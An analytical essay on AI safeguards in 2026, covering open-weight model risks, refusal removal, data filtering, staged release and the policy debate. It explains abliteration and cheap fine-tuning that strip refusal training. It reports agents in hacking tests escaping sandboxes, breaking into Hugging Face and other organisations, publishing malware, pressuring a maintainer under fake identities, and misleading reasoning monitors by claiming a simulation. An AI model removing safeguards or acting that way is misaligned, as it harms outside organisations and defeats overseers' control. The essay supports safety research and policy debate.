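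The critics' argument is weaker for deepfakes than for dependence. A company that refuses to make fake nudes of strangers loses some users, but ChatGPT and Claude refuse and still succeed commercially. Reducing dependence, however, means the most devoted customers use the product less. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many attached users protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Break reminders lose companies little business, partly because users can ignore them.

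Legal costs, however, give companies a reason to protect users. SpaceX has set aside $530 million for legal liabilities related to Grok, and Character.AI closed its chats to minors after families sued it. But a court can more easily assign blame for a photograph or a death than for a year of loneliness, so lawsuits put less pressure on companies to reduce dependence. Companies routinely run randomised tests to find which features keep people using their products. They could test daily limits the same way to see whether users end up better off, and publish the results.

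## What can safeguards do once a model can be downloaded?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the chatbot flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month, because existing copies will keep working whatever OpenAI later learns about them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two releases to show what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

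### Why the safeguards disappear

Most of the safeguards on a closed-weight service are separate from the model. A classifier is another program, and someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't have to use it. Account monitoring and bans don't work either, because the conversations never leave that computer and there is no account to close. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can add its own filters, but an attacker can run the model elsewhere.

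Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo it, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so closed-weight models are vulnerable too, although their developers can inspect the examples. An attacker doesn't have to write the examples, because the model will produce them if prompted, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

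Another way, abliteration, needs no training. Someone gives the model harmful and harmless requests, compares its activations and finds the pattern that leads to a refusal. Call this pattern r, a list of numbers scaled so that r·r = 1. They then edit the weights so that each list of activations x becomes

x − (x·r)r.

The new list has no component along the pattern, because (x·r) − (x·r)(r·r) = 0. The model works much as before but can no longer compute the signal that triggered refusals.

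Free tools strip the safeguards from smaller models in minutes, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. It reported on tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that scores how consistently models refuse requests a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, and an abliterated copy, modified to remove its refusals, scored about 3. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports that a stripped version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024 and now takes less than three.

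The score measures whether a model complies with a request, but the answer may still be useless. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and novices in Active Site's laboratory trial got little help from much better models. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for everyone else.

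### What the pre-mortem predicts

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that a keyword search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 uncensored models. Modifying a model costs hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most. That is far more than 20 cents, probably because it includes training the model to do a harmful task better as well as to stop refusing. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months.

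Based on that lag, Casper expected that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, and that a period of disruption in cybersecurity would follow. He sees credible risks of a major event "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and there has not yet been a major one.

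The main prediction is that the first such attack will involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. That describes almost every model except a handful of well-defended ones, so an attack that fits the prediction would only weakly support it. Learning which of the two kinds the attackers used would be more informative.

Terrorists seem to have relied mostly on commercial services so far. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using major frontier systems to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using models stripped of their safeguards, apart from one extremist chatbot. People who get enough help from a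 commercial chatbot have little reason to switch to a stripped model.

Other offenders have already switched to open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Hackers also ran open models in the attacks of autumn 2026.

### Where blocked attackers go

The invented example of 1,000 attackers shows how much switching matters. Without AI, 1% of them succeed, and with a model's help 3% do. If the developer's safeguard blocks 800 of them, six of the 200 who still get help succeed, as do eight of the 800 who get no help, for a total of 14.

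Now suppose that half of those blocked, 400 people, turn to an open-weight model without safeguards that is just as helpful. At a 3% success rate, 12 of them succeed. Four of the other 400 succeed, as do six of the 200 who were never blocked. The total rises from 14 to 22, so the safeguard prevents eight crimes instead of 16.

An open-weight model may also be less helpful than the closed one. In one case in the table, it raises the success rate to only 2%.

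| Blocked attackers who switch | Successes if the open model is as helpful | Successes if it is half as helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Half | 22 | 18 |
| All | 30 | 22 |

In general, if a share s of the blocked attackers switch, and the open model gives them a fraction q of the closed model's help, the safeguard prevents

N × e × (1 − s × q) × (p₁ − p₀)

successes, where the other symbols mean what they did before. The safeguard keeps its full value only if nobody switches or the open model is no help. Nobody has measured s. Six months' lag keeps q below 1, but probably not by much for tasks that last year's models could already do.

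Open-weight models undermine closed-weight safeguards most where those safeguards are strongest. Grok's chemistry filters were so cheap to break that using a free model with its safeguards removed saved attackers little money. In biology, where the safeguards on all four companies' models withstood attack in FAR.AI's test, a capable open-weight model would give attackers a way around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, because monitoring makes it harder to search the closed models directly.

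### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test how well this protection withstands tampering. In the main phase of training, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, or 8.4% of the documents. In the final phase, one version of the filter used the same rule. Another added a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, which cut removals from 9.4% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training required.

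The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biology used as a proxy for weapons knowledge when they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models largely resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

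The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the attack would cost about $100, so an attacker could afford to train for much longer. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether tamper resistance can yet be a meaningful barrier, and whether having to find suitable training text would slow an attacker down. O'Brien and colleagues already had a collection of relevant papers, but a novice would have to assemble one.

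When the researchers put the abstract of a scientific paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it as well as unfiltered ones. Further training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it. That is reassuring about experts, but a novice might need the model to explain the paper.

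Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test of gpt-oss in which OpenAI's filtering had little effect. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

Research on small models is more encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which filtering suppressed unwanted knowledge more strongly as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered medical text and also trained the model from the start to be worse at predicting it. To bring that model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone.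 Their model had one billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and medicine is a subject most developers would want to keep.

Biological design tools are harder to safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out data on viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still recover harmful abilities by fine-tuning such filtered models.

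O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed-weight service could filter material out of its training data, then let vetted users connect the model to a database of that material. An open-weight developer can't give the knowledge back only to trusted users.

### Staged release and duties on hosting sites

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, a step it cannot reverse. Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people could use it through the company's service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing a model in stages gives a company time to monitor users and change its mind before the weights are public.

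Their framework sorts models into three zones: developers release the weights of green models, offer yellow ones only in stages or to approved users, and suspend the release of red ones. Developers should judge a model by what a skilled group could make it do after fine-tuning, so an open-weight model reaches the danger line at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Z.AI was helping to write rules for its own products, but this test is stricter than the ones most developers apply. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

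After release, the sites that host models are the main place left to intervene. Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models whose safeguards have been removed, and it counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. That is about twice Casper's figure, probably because the searches differed and one model can appear in several repositories. The group also wants developers to make refusals harder to remove before they release a model. Its position falls in the middle ground because it doesn't call for an end to open-weight releases or a slowdown in AI.

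Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research, and that a model without refusals isn't necessarily harmful. He pointed to refusals that had hampered the company's investigation of its break-in. Hugging Face's case is stronger for researchers than for the general public. Instead of banning models stripped of refusals, a site could require a verified identity to download them.

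A ban would mostly stop people who lack the skill to strip a model themselves. It would also be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues report that hosting sites struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules. People would also repost stripped copies on other sites, as they did with the hacking tool ARTEX after GitHub stopped hosting the original. Still, most people look on the large sites, so removing stripped copies there would make them somewhat harder to get, with little burden on developers.

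### How restricting open models can reduce safety

Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model directly, check the developer's claims, and test it with the same tools attackers use. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Defenders can adapt one to their own network, and a government or company can't cut them off from it. Tse and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for many models.

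Gomes argues more broadly that restriction moves risk to places where nobody is watching. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, an open-weight model may be the only practical alternative to sending data to a foreign provider. If Western governments restrict such models, he expects users to turn to informal copies and to providers outside Western regulation. As indirect evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions but not how many complied. Gomes concedes that the features that make open weights useful to poorer countries also let people remove safeguards. He would put controls in the chips that run the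 models.

Commercial interests shape the debate too. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, a libertarian argument against restriction from the Cato Institute, notes that some of the people calling open models risky lead closed-model companies that compete with them.

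An American restriction would not bind the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models. In August 2026, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary vetting of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted the models themselves, Hindustan Times reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

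### Narayanan and Kapoor against Thompson

If open models catch up within months, governments have to decide how much effort to spend on delaying them. The journalist Derek Thompson, who considered this question in May 2026, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was still rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, such as radiology.

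Thompson disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is. He describes AI systems that could build better versions of themselves, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also argues that AI's dangers are emergent, meaning that models develop abilities even their developers did not foresee. On this view, past technologies are a poor guide, and cyberattacks and biological weapons may be only the first of many threats. He concludes that this can justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

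Narayanan and Kapoor replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. They don't rule out such measures, but they argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has. They complain that Thompson never says which restrictions he wants.

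Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they could be partly enforced because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material. Developers everywhere know the core techniques, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and eventually license what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and it would do more damage if society had not prepared.

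They also cite encryption software, which the American government restricted for export in the 1990s because criminals could use it. Courts and officials later lifted most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Their other example is automated tools that search for software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders adapted to them. The encryption case is a good reason to be wary of restricting useful software, but encryption mainly protects its users and doesn't teach anyone to attack. The search tools are a closer match, but attackers using them still had to work out how to exploit a flaw, which Claude Mythos Preview often did by itself.

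Narayanan and Kapoor would put the money into resilience instead. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws, including flaws outside technology companies' products. In biology, they want better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. An attacker can't get around these measures by switching to an open-weight model. In the invented example, defences that stopped half of the otherwise successful attempts would cut successes from 22 to 11, almost the level before AI.

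The two sides agree more than their labels suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run. Thompson's argument about emergent dangers also exposes a weakness in theirs. A hospital can prepare for stolen passwords, but nobody can prepare for an ability that developers haven't discovered. Delaying release would at least give testers time to look for it.

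### Who pays for resilience, and is there time?

Restrictions appeal to governments partly because AI companies and their customers bear most of the cost. Resilience needs public money and the cooperation of many agencies, hospitals and businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, and blame a system in which too many people can block a decision. They don't propose a budget or say who would pay for it, and governments have long neglected pandemic preparation.

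Private support through Project Glasswing went mostly into finding flaws, although repairing them turned out to be the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested elsewhere that AI companies be held liable for harm, which could give those companies a reason to pay for more repairs.

Resilience is also slow to build. If open-source maintainers kept repairing known flaws at their 2026 rates, roughly 65 to 89% of those flaws would remain at the end of a six-month lead. America's new DNA screening rules will take 340 days to come fully into force, almost twice the estimated lag of open-weight models. But resilience lasts longer, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and a screening system also works against people using next year's models.

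Months of delay can make some of this work possible. Mozilla repaired Firefox with a model that the public could not use. It could not have done so safely if attackers had received the same model on the same day. Developers can also repeat the delay with each new generation, so defenders could permanently keep a lead of a few months. That lead may grow if, as American officials allege, Chinese companies have been training their models on the output of American ones, because holding back the strongest closed models would then slow the open ones too.

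The delay matters little for other defences. Organisations could have fixed the weaknesses behind most of the autumn 2026 attacks years earlier, and the danger of unscreened DNA orders has been publicly known since 2006. More time helps only where someone has the money and staff to use it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that governments neglect resilience.

The case for restriction is strongest in biology, because a society would suffer far more harm in learning from its first engineered epidemic than from its first wave of stolen passwords. Filters on closed-weight models also work best in biology, and keeping dangerous text out of training data seems to work better there than for hacking. A government that wanted to restrict only a few open-weight models would have most reason to start with those that could help someone make a pandemic virus, though it would still need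 China's cooperation.

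## Do safeguards help when the AI itself disobeys?

During a training run in May 2026, OpenAI gave an AI agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to online files that the agent could not open because OpenAI had cut it off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events, the agent then tried to break into one of its few tools to reach the files, but failed. A filter that screened the request would have found nothing harmful in it.

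Most safeguards against misuse are designed to catch people with bad intentions, so they work poorly when the model itself initiates the harm. An input classifier checks the user's words, which are harmless in this case. Account monitoring flags suspicious customers, but the account may belong to the developer's own researchers. Tiered access depends on vetting people, and a hospital's good record doesn't show what an agent will do on the hospital's network. Refusal training changes the model itself, but it mostly teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and that may not carry over to actions the model chooses on its own.

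An output classifier has a better chance of stopping a disobedient AI, because it checks what the model writes regardless of who initiated it. Attack code looks much the same whether an agent writes it on its own or for a criminal, so a cybersecurity filter may stop both. The same filter would probably miss an agent that deleted a company's records with a password it was allowed to use.

The safeguards that carry over best work regardless of intentions. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, isolate it from the internet and monitor its actions. If an agent that answers customers' emails can read orders but can't delete them, it makes no difference whether a hacker or a flaw in its training leads it to try. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, said in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the problem is increasingly about what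 authority an AI has and which actions need approval. But an agent that must ask before every step saves little work, and a person who approves hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that agents had acted against outsiders during hacking tests. All three had switched off misuse safeguards for the tests to measure everything the models could do.

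| Who ran the tests | Safeguards switched off or missing | Internet access | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity filters, standard instructions and automatic review of actions | Blocked, but the agents got past the block | Intrusions at Hugging Face and one other service |
| Anthropic | Classifiers and monitoring | Left open by mistake | Intrusions at three organisations, and a fourth incident found later |
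| AISI | Cybersecurity classifiers | Open on purpose | No resulting harm found |

OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, where they downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for anything that might help them solve the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Hugging Face noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

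A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier signs is therefore mostly OpenAI's own. The filters were off for the attacking agents but on for Hugging Face's investigators, who had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, according to The Record.

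After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in which Claude broke into real organisations. The instructions had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models still had their safety training. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while an internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

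Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but later changed its mind. Its follow-up assessment reports a fourth incident, which the first review had missed, and a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: reading evidence in ways that justify continuing, and persisting with a task even when doing so could cause harm.

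UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused it. Mistakes in the instructions made some tasks look impossible to complete within the exercise, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

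### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

The filters on public products weren't running during these incidents, so the incidents don't show that those filters fail against a disobedient model. Anthropic tested them afterwards and found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and that the checks in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. New monitors that can interrupt an agent caught the behaviour reliably.

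That is better than one might expect of classifiers designed to catch misuse. The kind of task probably helped a lot, because the agents were hacking and their actions resembled the attacks that the classifiers had learned to recognise. The actions of an agent that misbehaved while managing a company's accounts would look different.

Another kind of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as part of the test. Models from other companies behaved similarly,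 though less markedly. A monitor that depends on a model's explanations can repeat the model's errors, which is a good reason to judge actions separately.

Newer models do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of a hacking test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do it to a real target.

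Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reached a similar conclusion about an earlier model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only when staff used it under monitoring. It argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Testing still has to continue, and testers will keep switching filters off to see what a model can do. During those tests, containment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says.

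### OpenAI's four layers

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it protects against its own models. OpenAI combines sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment; monitoring; alignment, which is training the model to behave as intended; and system-level controls built around the model. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as staff and then customers begin to use the model, because a useful agent needs access to real systems. For example, employees' agents may reach the company's code and internal messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

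OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandbox. It also requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

The monitoring layer has several steps, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Probes screen the model's activations and flag anything suspicious, even if this causes false alarms. A second AI model then reviews the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. A random 5% of the activity that the probes passed also goes to the second model, in case the probes missed something. Activity from frontier training runs goes straight to the second model. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major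 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

When a monitor or a person decides to stop a research job, a central service called Control Room can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses all requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This matters because the earlier failures came partly from not acting on an alert.

OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through the new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because the engineers already knew what they were looking for. A harder test came on September 20, when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitors flagged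 it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

In September the monitoring worked when the sandbox failed, as defence in depth is meant to ensure. But monitoring depends on being able to follow what a model is doing, and OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable.

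### From careful building to a slower pace

Anthropic used to hold that it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In September 2026, Amodei argued that investing in prevention was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow down so that prevention could keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

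Amodei argues for delay because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study those failures directly. His plan begins with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, then moves to coordination among companies and then among governments.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused some of their work since July.

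| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after the September incident | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, announced November 30 | Six weeks |

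In August, OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused general releases alongside its November delay. These are real sacrifices for companies in a race, but they are small compared with the delay Amodei wants, since six weeks is about a ninth of a year. A company that waits alone risks losing its lead without slowing anyone else, which is why he wants coordination and has proposed legislation.

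Hours after Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set level, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Their proposal goes beyond limits on use because it would restrict what companies may build.

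The limit would be hard to measure. OpenAI suggests basing it on other tests along with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a limit based on perplexity alone while its model became much more capable.

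### The case for restricting development

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, holds that governments must restrict the development of the most powerful AI, not just its deployment. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The incidents of 2026 partly support the group's reasoning, because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and rules about public release would not have covered it. But the incidents don't show that a ban is the only remedy, since stronger containment and a prompt response to the June alert might also have prevented that damage.

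Advocates of a halt, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, argue more generally that no safeguard will reliably contain a system much more intelligent than its designers. Developers can test safeguards only on systems that already exist, so the first superhuman system would also be the first real test of whether they can contain one. If it escaped and killed everyone, nobody could correct the mistake. Adding layers of safeguards would help little against a system that could plan around all of them at once.

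The evidence so far comes from weaker systems and is mixed. AISI found that its incident came close to succeeding in several cases and that human vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier, had prevented it. But newer models attacked less often in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape quickly. These results don't show what would happen with a system that understood its monitors better than their designers did.

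The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the middle camp that layered safeguards are worth having for today's systems, while models can still be caught disobeying. He doesn't expect the safeguards to hold against a much more capable system.

### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They argue that some safety measures may increase the danger. A climber who is certain to fall does better to fall from a low height, and equipment that only postpones the fall makes it worse. The argument has three assumptions:

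1. AI systems will eventually fail in a harmful way, whatever anyone does.
2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it does.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

If all three are true, safety measures lead to a larger disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system without safety measures fails early and does $1 billion of damage. With them, it avoids that failure but later reaches a level at which a failure would do $100 billion. If the later failure is certain, the measures have made things 100 times worse. More generally, if D₁ is the damage from the early failure, D₂ the damage from the later one and f the chance that the later one happens, the measures reduce expected damage only when

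f × D₂ < D₁.

Here f would have to be below 1%. The larger the gap between the two failures, the closer to perfect the safety measures must be.

The third assumption fits what companies have done. OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had tested its safeguards, so better safeguards will let it build the more powerful model. But safeguards make a potential failure more harmful only if the company would otherwise have stopped. If competitors would have trained equally powerful models without safeguards, adding them provides protection without making AI more powerful.

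The first assumption is more open to doubt. If the chance of a disastrous failure is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more years pass. But if the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of never having a disaster is about 81%. Failure is inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues reply that developers would need to come close to perfection and stay there, which they think is very hard. Nobody has evidence that the risk is halving every year or that it couldn't fall that fast.

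Their argument also depends on an early failure stopping AI development for good. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused, made repairs and resumed most of its work. If developers respond to every failure this way, leaving out safety measures would lead to the $1 billion loss and then the $100 billion one as well. A failure that merely embarrassed a company probably wouldn't be frightening enough to end development.

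Training a model to behave well may postpone a failure, while restricting the model's permissions makes the failure less harmful when it happens. Someone who accepts the argument could still favour narrow permissions, isolated networks and spending on resilience, although the problem would return with a system powerful enough to get around those limits.

The middle camp would make each increase in power depend on evidence of safety. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds. Pacing is meant to weaken the link in the third assumption, because a company would have to use better safeguards to reduce the risk instead of using them only to move faster. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI said in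 September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, until it can be done safely.

A rough calculation shows why the pace matters to both sides. In Anthropic's simulated test, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% with Mythos 5 to 30% with Mythos 5.1, which came out about three months later. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion with each version, it would drop below 1% after four more versions, or about a year at that speed. Amodei worried that a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026. An extra year would therefore be valuable, provided that the rate kept falling and that a model's behaviour in a simulation was a good guide to its behaviour outside one. Supporters of a halt most doubt that simulations are a good guide, and the 2026 incidents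 give them some reason to, since Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

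## Can limits on use address job loss, persuasion and concentrated power?

Before the November 2026 US midterms, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had AI chatbots text voters despite being, in his words, "personally pretty against AI". One Democratic firm had sent more than 3 million such texts, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns usually give the chatbot approved material to work from, and most states don't require them to tell voters they are texting with an AI. A safeguard would have no reason to block these conversations, because the campaign is acting lawfully and the voters who reply do so by choice.

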